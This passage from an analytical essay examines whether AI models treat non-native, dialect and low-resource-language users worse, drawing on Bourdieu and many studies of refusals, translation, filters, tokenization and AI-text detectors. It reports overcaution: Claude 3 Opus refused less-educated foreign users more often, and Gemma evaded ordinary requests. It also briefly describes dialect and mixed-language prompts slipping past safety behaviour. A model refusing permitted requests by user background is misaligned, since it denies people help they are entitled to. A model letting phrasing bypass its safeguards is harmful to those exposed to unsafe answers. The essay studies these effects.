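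This resembles Woolard's experiment in Barcelona, where students rated the same person differently depending on the language they heard. Sonnet's drop could reflect a bias against non-native speakers, but it could also come from a clumsy adaptation to the supposed user, since Sonnet answered several questions in languages such as Spanish, French and Indonesian. GPT-4o scored 93% or 94% for both groups under either label.

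### Learner errors and newer models

Tests with more errors in the request show larger drops, but it is hard to add errors without changing the question. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) identified typical features of learners' English from large collections of their essays and other writing. They then had a language model rewrite six standard tests in the English of basic and intermediate learners with ten different first languages. The seven models they tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini.

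On TruthfulQA, which the MIT team also used, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.0% in standard English, 75.0% in intermediate learners' English and 73.5% in basic learners' English. For o4-mini, the scores were 76.1%, 68.2% and 66.7%. Regional dialects such as Irish and Australian English lowered scores less, to averages of 79.4% for Gemini and 73.4% for o4-mini.

Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 46.3% on other tests, but the rewriting seems to have damaged many of the questions. Each WinoGrande question has two answers, so guessing would get about half the questions right, but all seven models averaged less than that on the learner versions. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, six of the seven models fell from original scores of 91% to 96% to between 75% and 77% in basic learners' English. Such different models are unlikely to score so similarly unless many of the same problems had become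 unanswerable.

In one example from the paper, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert". The researchers used another model to reject versions that changed the meaning, but human checkers found changed meanings in about 16% of a sample it had accepted. The TruthfulQA scores may therefore overstate the penalty for learner errors. Real learners also write unclear questions, but they can explain what they meant.

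In *Lost in Translation* (unrelated to ADL's report of the same name), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) started with requests for writing help that Chinese-speaking users had sent to chatbots. A model translated these into English at different levels of fluency, and 34 open-weight models answered a sample of 5,000. Another model scored the prompts on a four-point scale for features such as content, vocabulary and spelling. For each extra point on one of these features, the answer scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five. By comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

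The models seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but prompts with weaker vocabulary or organisation got answers that were weaker in the same ways. This could disadvantage someone who asks a chatbot to write a cover letter because their own English isn't good enough.

However, part of the effect has little to do with English. The content measure, which made one of the largest differences, rates how relevant and well developed the ideas are. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, more fluent prompts generally got better answers, but prompts with better grammar got slightly worse ones. The study therefore gives little reason to think that models penalise grammatical mistakes as such.

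Neither of these studies measured refusals, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the MIT experiment on the leading models of late 2026. It is unknown whether any of these models refuses less-educated foreign users more often, as Claude 3 Opus did.

### Dialect and declared identity

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models respond to a user's declared identity or to the way the user writes. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Others had no description of the user, but their instruction was written in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

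Qwen never refused. Gemma evaded the task much more often when the user claimed to belong to a group than when he wrote in a dialect associated with one. It evaded the task 630 times in about 2,200 attempts when the user declared that he was Black, compared with 116 times when the instruction was in African American English. It did so 95 times when the instruction was in standard English with no declaration, and 16 times when it was in Singlish.

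Gemma's 1,743 failures to complete a sentence were rarely safety refusals. Only 38 were outright refusals, and the rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. The declared White and Singaporean users also received 848 evasions in total, so introducing oneself seems to have confused the model whatever the identity. Gemma still failed to answer the declared Black user 7.5 percentage points more often than the White one.

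Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rates a "dialect jailbreak" and warn that dialect speakers get less filtered answers. In one example, about a former American congressman, users who said they were Black or Singaporean got vague references to misused campaign funds or legal trouble, while prompts written in dialect got answers that mentioned a conviction and prison. The blunter answers are also more informative, so they are hard to see as a loss of protection.

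The researchers represented each dialect with a single instruction, which they drafted with a language model's help and checked against linguistic guidelines. The rest of the prompt stayed in standard English. When the question itself is in dialect, models do seem to lose accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) looked at questions that models had answered correctly in standard English. On one broad test of knowledge, accuracy on these questions fell by 7 to 20 percentage points in Singaporean and African American English. This overstates the gap somewhat because, as in Migone's test, the dialect versions could only match the standard English score or fall below it.

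### What a chatbot remembers

Few people state their schooling and nationality before asking a chatbot a question, but the chatbot may already have this information. Features such as ChatGPT's Memory store details about users and use them in later conversations. If someone once asked for help with an English exam, that detail could be included with a later question about medicine. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite Memory as a reason to take their artificial set-up seriously, though a stored note would rarely read like Alexei's biography.

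Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested stored user profiles directly. Drawing on Bourdieu, they wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of thirty profiles, varying details such as family background, connections and personal assets. They gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how a man would feel about an unexpected promotion. The right answers did not depend on the user's background.

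Six models were significantly more accurate with the advantaged profiles, and one was more accurate with the disadvantaged profiles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with an advantaged one and 77.4% with a disadvantaged one, so adding either kind of profile lowered its accuracy by more than the difference between the two kinds. DeepSeek-R1 had a wider gap, scoring 81.6% with an advantaged profile and 76.6% with a disadvantaged one. The profiles did not vary the user's English separately, so these results are evidence about social position in general.

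Developers may be able to reduce such gaps with little training data. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples that rewarded ignoring irrelevant personal details. In one, the advantage for privileged users fell from 1.7 percentage points to 0.4. In the other, a 5.5-point gap became a 2.3-point gap in the opposite direction. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions.

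A chatbot can also pick up clues about a user from earlier messages. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed 8,011 real conversations before questions about medicine, law, benefits and salaries. Llama 3 70B gave Black and White users significantly different answers to just under half of the medical questions. Overall, it was more likely to advise Black users to seek medical attention, so a difference is not always a disadvantage.

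The test was also unusually sensitive. For medicine and law, the researchers chose the questions each model was least certain about, and with thousands of conversations, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. They compared users by traits such as ethnicity, age and region of birth, but not by command of English. The earlier conversations also differed in subject as well as style, so the results can't be attributed to wording alone.

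The type of clue about a user's background also affects the results. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared explicit statements of background with names and conversation histories. Explicit statements in the user's message strongly influenced the models, but the models did not seem to connect a name or a history directly with the same background. A test that states a user's identity therefore can't show how a model would treat someone who merely writes like a member of that group.

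### Judging the speaker along with the message

Bourdieu argued, using the mayor of Pau as his example, that the value of an utterance depends on who says it. Claude 3 Opus's refusals fit this account well. Dr Patel and Alexei both had imperfect English, but highly educated foreigners like Dr Patel received hardly any extra refusals. Their other cultural capital seems to have made up for their weak linguistic capital.

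Bourdieu's listeners, such as teachers and employers, judge a speaker by accent, often without noticing. In these experiments, by contrast, explicit statements about the user had some of the largest effects on the models, while fluent second-language writing made almost no difference. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which native English speakers perceived non-native speakers as less intelligent and trustworthy, and suggest that models learned a similar bias from their training data. They also suggest that human raters who knew little about a subject rewarded answers that confirmed their own mistaken beliefs. Their experiment could not test either explanation.

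Still, the Claude 3 Opus result is unusual because it supports the first three of the five claims at once. The model gave worse service to people with both weak English and little schooling, and they were the ones who went without an answer. But the result comes from one old model responding to fictional people, and GPT-4 showed no such rise in refusals at the time.

The results are fairly reassuring for people who switch to English and already write it well. Beginners face more risk, mainly because a model may misunderstand them or give a poorer answer to a poorly developed request. They could leave out their nationality and schooling when these are irrelevant to the question, but they would have to know that such details can affect the answer. Even then, a chatbot with a memory might use details from earlier conversations.

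## Whether users can switch to English or translate

Beginners whose English might confuse a chatbot can write in Lao or Yoruba and have a machine translate the message into English. This is a serious objection to applying Bourdieu's theory to AI safety, because people in the linguistic markets he described, such as a Béarnais peasant who had to speak formal French in court, could not get the legitimate language on demand.

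Users who know English can type their requests in it, and those who don't can paste their question into a free translation program and give the chatbot the result. The company can also build translation into the system, so that a Swahili message is automatically translated into English before it reaches the model. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes machine translation for 1,600 languages, far more than any safety test covers. If switching to English or translating gives everyone the protection that English speakers have, with little or no effort, the fourth of the five claims is false, and safety gaps cannot reproduce disadvantage, however large they look in tests.

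Bourdieu's speakers, such as the elderly woman in Béarn, switched only between languages they already knew. Machine translation can let people use a language they don't know, so the objection depends on how good the translation is and who uses it.

### Which language people use with AI

Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 54,841 regular users of Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot in 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. For each country, they compared the share of users who wrote mainly in English with the estimated share of the population who knew English. The share writing mainly in English was generally smaller than the share who knew it in Europe and the Americas, but often larger in Asia and Africa. African languages were almost entirely missing from the logs.

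They also found that languages in which models scored below about 65% on exam questions were generally used less than a hundredth as often as English. Even Arabic was in this group. Models averaged 64.6% in the languages of Europe and the Americas, compared with 41.3% in African languages.

People may be giving up on languages that models handle badly, but the same pattern would appear if each country's English speakers were the first to take up AI. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that AI adoption is 20% lower than expected in countries where low-resource languages predominate, after allowing for wealth, demographics and internet access. Some people who can't switch to English may therefore not be using AI at all, so they would be missing from conversation logs.

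*RealityTest* (2026) mainly studies how people find out whether they are talking to a machine, but the researchers also asked 784 online survey participants about their languages. They recruited a separate group for each language in the table.

| Group | People | Mainly use this language | Use AI in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 197 | 76% | 96% |
| Spanish | 152 | 85% | 64% |
| French | 142 | 64% | 50% |
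| Mandarin | 142 | 49% | 30% |
| Hindi | 151 | 86% | 13% |

Most of the Hindi group lived in India and mainly used Hindi, but only 20 of the 151 used AI in Hindi. The group isn't typical of Hindi speakers, since 91% used AI every day and all took paid surveys online. The figure shows the extent to which people who know English may switch to it, but it doesn't show how many Indians could switch.

Over half of the Mandarin group lived in Canada or the United Kingdom, so many of them may have switched to English for many things besides AI. But not everyone in an English-speaking country switches. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed logs in which 60.7% of conversations were in English and the rest were in languages such as Persian, Chinese and Yoruba. These are shares of conversations, so a few heavy users could skew them. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may act as a language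 broker between multilingual users and Australian institutions. Someone who writes in Persian to get a letter in English is already using the chatbot as a translator.

People also vary their language by topic. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole. Most students spoke the Creole with family and friends, and 59.5% mainly used Dutch at university. For AI, 66.7% chose English, which was not the main language in any other setting.

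Each student then had two short conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and culture. The Creole and Spanish together made up 14.9% of messages in the first conversation and 23.6% in the second. Across all 42 students, this rise could have been due to chance. The rise was much clearer among the 18 who used GPT-5.5, whose share went from 2.8% to 22.4%. The chatbot always opened in English, which probably encouraged students to do the same, but some still switched from English when discussing local food and culture.

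### Reasons for choosing English

Ivanova, Fedorova and Artemova surveyed 301 writers born in 49 countries for *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025). Nearly half of the multilingual writers used AI only in English, and 60% of those had never tried using it in another language. Some avoided using it in Swahili, Bulgarian, Turkish, Tagalog or Georgian because they wrongly believed that chatbots did not support these languages. The respondents write for a living, so poor writing skills are unlikely to explain these choices.

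Their mistake is closer to self-censorship than to misrecognition in Bourdieu's sense. Someone who thinks ChatGPT can't read Georgian has a false belief about a product, and trying it once would correct that belief. But many of these writers had no bad experience with a chatbot that could have taught them to censor themselves.

*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) surveyed 1,533 Italian chatbot users, of whom 95% used Italian with chatbots and 52% used English. Among the 529 who commented on their choice, the largest group said it depended on the context, often with English for work and Italian for personal matters. Some thought English produced more reliable results, especially for images. Others used English because they needed a text in English, wanted technical information or were practising the language.

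English does work better for many tasks, and believing so in those cases isn't misrecognition. Misrecognition would require a further belief, such as that English speakers deserve the better service or that Italian is unfit for serious questions. None of these surveys asked about such beliefs, so they provide little evidence of misrecognition. One writer surveyed by Ivanova and colleagues gave a reason unrelated to AI for not using a language: "Since I left the village, I haven't spoken it". Bourdieu would have said that this language lacked a market.

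### Translating before the model answers

Translation can recover much of the accuracy that models lose in low-resource languages. *BYOL* (2026) tested models on exam questions in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of the Canadian Arctic, and on the same questions translated into English by a specialised program. Translation raised accuracy by 14.6% for GPT-4o and 11.5% for GPT-5. The researchers had to build the program themselves, and it translated Inuktitut better than Microsoft's commercial translator and far better than general-purpose language models. An Inuktitut speaker who asked a chatbot to translate the question first would therefore probably gain less.

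*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested translation on a different task. Two models checked claims against evidence in Romanian and Greek, then repeated the checks after machine translation into English.

| Language and model | Accuracy in the original | Accuracy after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian, Llama | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Romanian, Qwen | 34.2% | 42.6% |
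| Greek, Llama | 24.7% | 64.2% |
| Greek, Qwen | 46.8% | 51.1% |

Translation helped in every case, but much more with Llama than with Qwen. Llama's accuracy on the English material was 80%, about 30 percentage points higher than a Romanian speaker would get even with translation. The paper attributes part of the remaining gap to context that the translation simplified or lost.

Translation does not always cause losses like these. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) compared human and machine translations of school test questions across 43 languages, and the two models it tested did no worse on the machine translations. But a frightened person's message, unlike a test question, may be incomplete and carelessly worded, and its tone may matter as much as its literal content.

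Translation can easily lose tone. When the *RealityTest* researchers machine-translated their survey from English, a French-speaking author noticed that conversational passages no longer sounded like conversation. The team had to instruct the model to write what a native speaker would say. Participants then understood the scenarios well in all five languages, but more of them found the wording awkward in Chinese and Hindi. If a distressed message loses its tone in the same way, the model might answer the question and miss the distress, though these experiments did not test that.

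Translation can't supply local facts either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots answered questions about Hindi news less accurately than questions about English news, although accuracy for French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4% of English. The models understood Hindi well. Their usual mistake was to miss the relevant Hindi article, find an English one on the same subject with different details, and answer confidently from that. Translating the question into English would not help a model find the Hindi article and might make it less likely to search for it.

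A user who switches languages may also get a different account of events. RealKM's *Are chatbots widening the digital language gap?* summarises an experiment at Johns Hopkins University in which researchers gave models invented news articles that contradicted one another. The models tended to repeat the claims in the article written in the language of the question. If an English article called an Indian politician corrupt and a Hindi article praised the same person, the answer depended on which language the user asked in. An English answer would have been more informative for the Persian speakers in the ADL's audit, but it could be worse for someone asking about a dispute in an Indian town.

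The answer also has to come back in a language the user can read. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) compared machine translations of crisis and pandemic information with human ones, using BLEU, a score that rises towards 100 as the wording becomes more similar. Scores are hard to compare across languages, because some languages offer more ways of wording the same thing, but they are more useful within one language. They show little recent progress in translating from English into Swahili or Bengali. GPT-4o scored 34.0 in Swahili and 16.6 in Bengali, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 33.5 and 15.0. A good translation can score low because it uses different words, so these figures don't prove that the advice would be unsafe. But a reader who knows no English can't check whether a dose or a warning has changed in translation.

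None of these experiments counted harmful answers. A model will presumably treat a dangerous request in good English as it treats other dangerous requests in English. Switching to English should therefore help where English is the safest language. But Grok was safer in Bengali than in English in the Stanford test, so translating a Bengali request into English could make its answer less safe. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2024 study by Yoo, Yang and Lee in which requests that mixed languages drew unsafe behaviour more often than requests in English, so mixing languages is not a safe compromise.

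### Translating before a filter decides

A company could leave the conversation in the user's language and translate only the copy that its safety filter reads. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta and two universities, compared filters that read the original text with filters that read an English translation. It used posts and comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, in 17 languages.

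The best combination of translator and English filter outperformed the best ready-made filter for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. Picking the best of many combinations after the fact somewhat overstates translation's advantage, but translation still did better in 12 of the 16 when the researchers used one fixed filter. It did better in only three of the seven languages that had a filter trained on similar posts in the original language. Most languages have no such filter, so translation may often be the best choice available.

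The benefit was generally larger for languages with more digital text and better translation, so the researchers warn that translation could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. But this depends on which system filters the posts. When a small Llama model judged them, translation improved its accuracy in six of the seven low-resource languages, though specialised English filters usually did better still.

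Safety training can interfere with translation. The same Llama model sometimes refused to translate toxic posts, so the filter never received a translation. After extra training in translation, the model refused less often in every language, and in a small sample that people checked, it no longer refused at all. But the extra training improved the final classification mostly in high-resource languages and sometimes reduced accuracy in low-resource ones.

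A translator can also make a message look safer than it is. *Omnilingual MT* distinguishes added toxicity, where the translation is more offensive than the original, from deleted toxicity, where it is less offensive. It concentrates on added toxicity because it finds that customers mind it more. Deleted toxicity is the greater danger for a safety filter, which would pass a message whose threat or slur the translator had removed. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes how translating Singlish may similarly lose abuse that depends on implication or context.

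Some dangers may be easier to detect in translated text than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* hypothesises that acts such as demanding money or asking a child to keep a secret are easier to recognise across languages than offensive words are. If so, a filter applied to translations might catch a scam in Hausa more reliably than a slur. Nobody has yet built the test sets needed to check this hypothesis.

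Developers may be able to avoid translating each message. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model trained on 13 high-resource languages, chosen to represent clusters that together contain 100 languages. The approach relies on similarities between related languages, so a language unlike any of the 13 would probably benefit least.

### The cost of text and the need for speech

Users of many languages also face a higher price for the same text. AI companies usually charge developers by the token, and the software that divides text into tokens tends to split other languages into more pieces than English. *Inherited Weights* (2026) measures the difference with parallel versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights:

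token premium = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English for the same text

A premium of 2 means the text costs twice as much as its English equivalent and takes up twice as much of the model's limited working space. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) compares seven current tokenizers and reports that the median language had a premium between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. French had a premium of 1.31 to 1.58 despite its abundant text, while Chinese took slightly fewer tokens than English on DeepSeek's tokenizer.

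The highest premiums depend heavily on which company made the tokenizer. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that Khmer needed about 13 times as many tokens as English with tokenizers from Mistral and NVIDIA, but no script needed more than 3.4 times as many with Google's. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Bengali had a premium of 1.56 with GPT-4o and about 4.5 with two open-weight models. Yoruba had the highest premium of the languages tested with GPT-4o even though it uses Latin letters, so an unfamiliar script isn't the only cause.

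These costs are a weak reason to expect lasting disadvantage. Someone using a free chatbot doesn't pay by the token, although a clinic or school that builds its own service may. It can often save more by changing models than by changing languages. According to *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), the same English conversation cost 16 times as much with GPT-4o as with Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. The extra tokens matter more to a school that runs an open-weight model offline to avoid fees, because they take up memory and leave less room for the conversation. Translating into English first doesn't entirely avoid them if a language model does the translating, since it still has to process the original.

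People who can't read face a harder problem, because they can neither paste text into a translator nor check the result. They need a system that recognises their speech, translates it, translates the answer back and reads it aloud. If each of these four steps preserved the meaning 95% of the time and errors were independent, the whole chain would preserve it only about 81% of the time. Speech technology also works well in fewer languages than text technology does. *RealityTest* used French rather than Arabic, which has a similar number of speakers, because speech models supported French better. If Arabic is a difficult case, speakers of small unwritten languages have little chance of getting reliable help.

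### The ability to switch as capital

A follower of Bourdieu can accept that many people switch languages but reply that the ability to switch is itself linguistic capital. A Nigerian lawyer who knows both Hausa and English can choose between them, as the mayor of Pau could choose between his languages, while a farmer who knows only Hausa depends on a translator.

In the Italian survey, 56.5% of chatbot users with degrees used English with AI, compared with 38.2% of those without. In the comments, 26 people said that they used Italian almost exclusively because they didn't know another language well enough, and that this stopped them from using the chatbot as they wished. Education may not explain the whole difference, since graduates may also have more work that calls for English. Italian is also a high-resource language, so the safety benefit of switching from it to English may be small.

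Kinds of capital other than command of English could also help. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in the United Kingdom and the United States. People who placed themselves near the top of society used chatbots more often than those near the bottom, and more for work and writing. Language can't explain this difference, since everyone in the survey spoke English natively. Frequent users probably have more chances to discover that a bad answer improves in another language or after translation. But daily smartphone use was similar in all three classes, so in those countries at least, it isn't only the better off who have the equipment to run a translation program.

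A simple calculation shows how switching could turn a gap between languages into a gap between people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of risky requests in English and 9% in language L. If a group sends a share *s* of its risky requests in English and the rest in L, the harmful share of the answers it receives is:

exposure = *s* × 1% + (1 − *s*) × 9%

A well-educated group that uses English 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.8%, with 0.9% from English and 0.9% from L. A group that uses English 20% of the time has an exposure of 7.4%, with 0.2% from English and 7.2% from L. Both groups speak L and use the same chatbot, but the second receives about four times as many harmful answers per request. Testing the chatbot only in L would give a rate of 9% for both groups.

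The average can still make the first group look safer than it is. If its members write in English about work and in L about health or family, the tenth of their requests sent in L produces half of their harmful answers, and their risk on those personal questions is still 9%. The Italians who kept English for work and the students in Curaçao who used the Creole for local culture suggest that people do divide their languages this way. Bilingual users may therefore be least protected when they ask about subjects like health and family, where a bad answer would hurt them most.

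Switching to English helps only if English is safer. In the Stanford test, Grok's rates were 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. At those rates, Bengali speakers with more linguistic capital would be worse off, because those who used English 90% of the time would have an exposure of 21.0%, compared with 14.2% for those who used it 20% of the time.

### When translation closes the gap

The reply fails if the system translates automatically, accurately and at no cost to the user, because nobody then needs to know English, or even to know that another language would be safer. The table shows, for the invented example, what happens if automatic translation lowers the rate for requests in L from 9% to 3%, and then to the English rate of 1%.

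| Harmful answers to requests in L | Group using English 90% of the time | Group using English 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9%, without translation | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| 3%, with imperfect translation | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 1%, with accurate translation | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Even imperfect translation shrinks the difference between the groups from 5.6 percentage points to 1.4, and the group with less English gains most. With accurate translation, the difference disappears. Being able to switch to English would still be useful elsewhere, but it would no longer lead to safer answers.

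Users who switched to English or translated would get the English standard of safety, which has its own faults. Five models in the test by Chang and colleagues sometimes wrote the letter to the controlling boyfriend when asked in English too, so a perfect translator would not have protected every woman who asked in Chinese. Choi and colleagues found that English would not help much with local customs either. But these failures would affect people regardless of how much English they knew.

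Accuracy is the hardest of the three conditions to meet. A company can make translation automatic and cover its cost, but there is little text in Inuktitut or Twi for building a good translator. For a major language such as Spanish, the remaining obstacles are mostly in product design. The fourth claim is most plausible for people who know no widely supported language and whose own language is translated badly by machines, especially if they can't read. Surveys of online workers and logs of regular chatbot users are likely to miss these people.

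## Evidence of lasting consequences

The fifth claim is that bad treatment leads to lasting losses of health, money, qualifications or standing. Most safety tests evaluate only the model's answer, so the closest evidence comes from studies of who uses AI, how detection software treats second-language writers, what happened when social media companies neglected some languages, and how scientists fare once AI helps with their English.

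### AI use in countries with low-resource languages

People who don't use AI miss whatever advantages it brings. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that adoption is about 20% lower than expected, which comes from *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of 147 economies. The researchers sorted languages by how much web text exists in them. They then used GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from the CIA World Factbook, and classed the country by that language.

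In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries with low-resource languages, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. But those countries also tend to be poorer. After allowing for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, the gap shrank from 11.4 percentage points to about 2.1, so income and infrastructure seem to matter much more than language.

| Method | Estimated gap (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
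|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |
| Weighting similar countries more heavily | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting combined with regression | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Weighted model for percentages (main estimate) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |

Two of the four intervals barely include zero. The main estimate is a 21% shortfall, with an interval from 4% to 38%. Few well-served countries resemble the poorly served ones, so the weighted comparisons have an effective sample size of about 21 countries.

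The classification puts Benin, where the official language is French, among the high-resource countries and its neighbour Burkina Faso among the low-resource ones. A farmer in Benin who speaks only Fon therefore counts as living in a high-resource country.

The usage figures are also rougher than they look. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe how Microsoft calculates them, before a correction for people who use AI on both kinds of device:

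AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

The data come mainly from Windows computers. The last term assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as their general web use, an assumption the researchers say is hard to check. In places where most people go online by phone, much of the estimate depends on it.

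Microsoft also pools countries for which it has little data. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* gives Benin, Burkina Faso and ten other West African countries the same figure, 9.3%. No analysis of such data could find a difference between Benin and Burkina Faso, even if language causes one, so the pooling may hide part of the gap. It also makes the result look more certain than it is, because the twelve countries share one estimate and so don't provide separate evidence.

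Misra and colleagues also did not adjust for schooling or literacy, although they mention that low literacy can keep people from using AI. If people in these countries have had less schooling on average, part of the gap may reflect that rather than how well models handle their languages.

A stronger test is whether use rises when models improve in a language. Both happened in South Korea, but it is unclear how far one caused the other. The country's adoption rate rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second. On a Korean university entrance test, GPT-3.5 had scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. But Microsoft also credits new government policies and a craze for cartoon-style images made with ChatGPT. The craze began in April 2025, the same month all users got access to GPT-4o, so the timing doesn't show whether people came for the better Korean or for the images.

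Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) lists the economies where AI use grew fastest after the first half of 2025. South Korea, Thailand and Japan come first, with increases of 34% to 43%, and the report gives better local-language performance as one reason. El Salvador is also listed, at 25.7%, slightly ahead of Vietnam. Models already worked well in Spanish, so something else must have driven growth there, and it may have contributed in Asia too.

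None of this is evidence about safety in particular. People may avoid a chatbot because its Khmer is clumsy, even if it has never given them a dangerous answer. Low adoption also limits the harm from weak safeguards, because people who don't use a chatbot can't be hurt by its advice, though they miss its benefits.

What people use AI for affects how much they stand to lose. In the Copilot logs that Daepp and Slaughter studied, schoolwork was the main use for most users in two-thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries, while leisure was more common in richer ones. Early studies of the internet found the reverse, with disadvantaged users spending more of their time on entertainment. This may be because students were the first to adopt AI in poorer countries. But if the pattern is real, people there are using chatbots for schooling, which Bourdieu thought decided their prospects,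 so a good AI tutor could help them a great deal and a bad one could do lasting harm.

### From a bad answer to a lasting loss

Suppose a chatbot gives a Hausa speaker the wrong dose of a medicine. For this to become a lasting loss, the user must follow the advice, nobody must catch the mistake in time, and the illness must cost more than a few bad days, perhaps a job or a year of school. The number of lasting losses per 10,000 risky questions is:

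losses = 10,000 × *h* × *a* × *d*

Here *h* is the share of responses that are harmful, *a* is the share of harmful responses that people act on, and *d* is the share of those cases that do lasting damage. In the earlier example, the invented values of *h* are 1% in English and 9% in language L. If *a* is 20% and *d* is 5% in both languages, every 10,000 responses lead to 1 case of lasting damage in English and 9 in L.

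But *a* probably isn't the same for everyone. A family with a nurse among its friends can check a dose with a phone call, which is social capital in Bourdieu's sense. If people who write in L have fewer such contacts and act on 40% of harmful answers, their losses double to 18, even though the chatbot is no worse. Existing research is mostly about *h*, but whether the fifth claim is true depends on the other two terms.

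For medical advice, the evidence of lasting harm is indirect. Neither *HealMed* nor the study by Kempermann and colleagues followed patients, so neither can estimate *a* or *d*.

The lasting effects of fraud are even further from being measured. Choi and colleagues tested whether models would help scammers, not whether they would warn victims. Even a test of such warnings would not show whether the victims went on to pay. Losing savings to a scammer could have lasting effects, since the money might have paid for a course or a move to a city with better jobs.

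A single mistake can have lasting consequences for a benefits or legal claim. A claimant who misses a deadline because a chatbot mistranslated a letter may not get another chance, and the people most likely to need the translation can't check it against the original. Kearney and colleagues tested a model's answers about benefits and law but measured only its advice, so it is again an inference that anyone lost a claim.

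All three routes are plausible, and the loss to an individual could be severe. But the answer tests can't show how often such losses occur. If people usually ignore bad advice or check it with someone, even a ninefold gap between languages might have little lasting effect on anyone's life.

### AI detectors and second-language writers

Schools and journals use software to estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text. These detectors neither answer nor refuse requests, so they are a comparison with safety behaviour rather than an example of it. The comparison is useful because a detector's error can lead so directly to a lost qualification. A student can ask again after a chatbot wrongly refuses a request, but may have to defend an essay before a disciplinary panel if a detector wrongly flags it.

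The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, included in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They ran seven AI-text detectors on essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on the American ones. The TOEFL essays that all seven mislabelled had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording. Writers with a limited vocabulary tend to make predictable word choices, as language models do.

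When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors made far fewer mistakes. Simplifying the American essays led to more mistakes. Students whose own writing might be wrongly flagged as AI-generated could therefore lower that risk by having ChatGPT revise it.

The American eighth-graders differed from the TOEFL candidates in more than their English. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared manuscripts by non-native academics with versions corrected by native-speaking editors, which kept the author and content constant. They had 135,389 such pairs and tested 13 publicly available detectors. The table shows how often five of the detectors flagged texts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers could safely assume people had written.

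| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An author's risk of a false alarm depends mostly on which detector an institution uses. Professional editing, which lets authors buy something like linguistic capital, cut false alarms by more than half with MAGE but increased them with Fast-DetectGPT. Paying for better English therefore doesn't reliably protect a writer.

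Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so their results can't show bias against second-language writers. Log-rank flagged everything and would presumably flag native speakers' writing as well. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts and has a stake in findings about what editing can do.

The size of the bias in commercial products is also disputed. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied to Liang and colleagues that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin has a commercial interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for outsiders to test.

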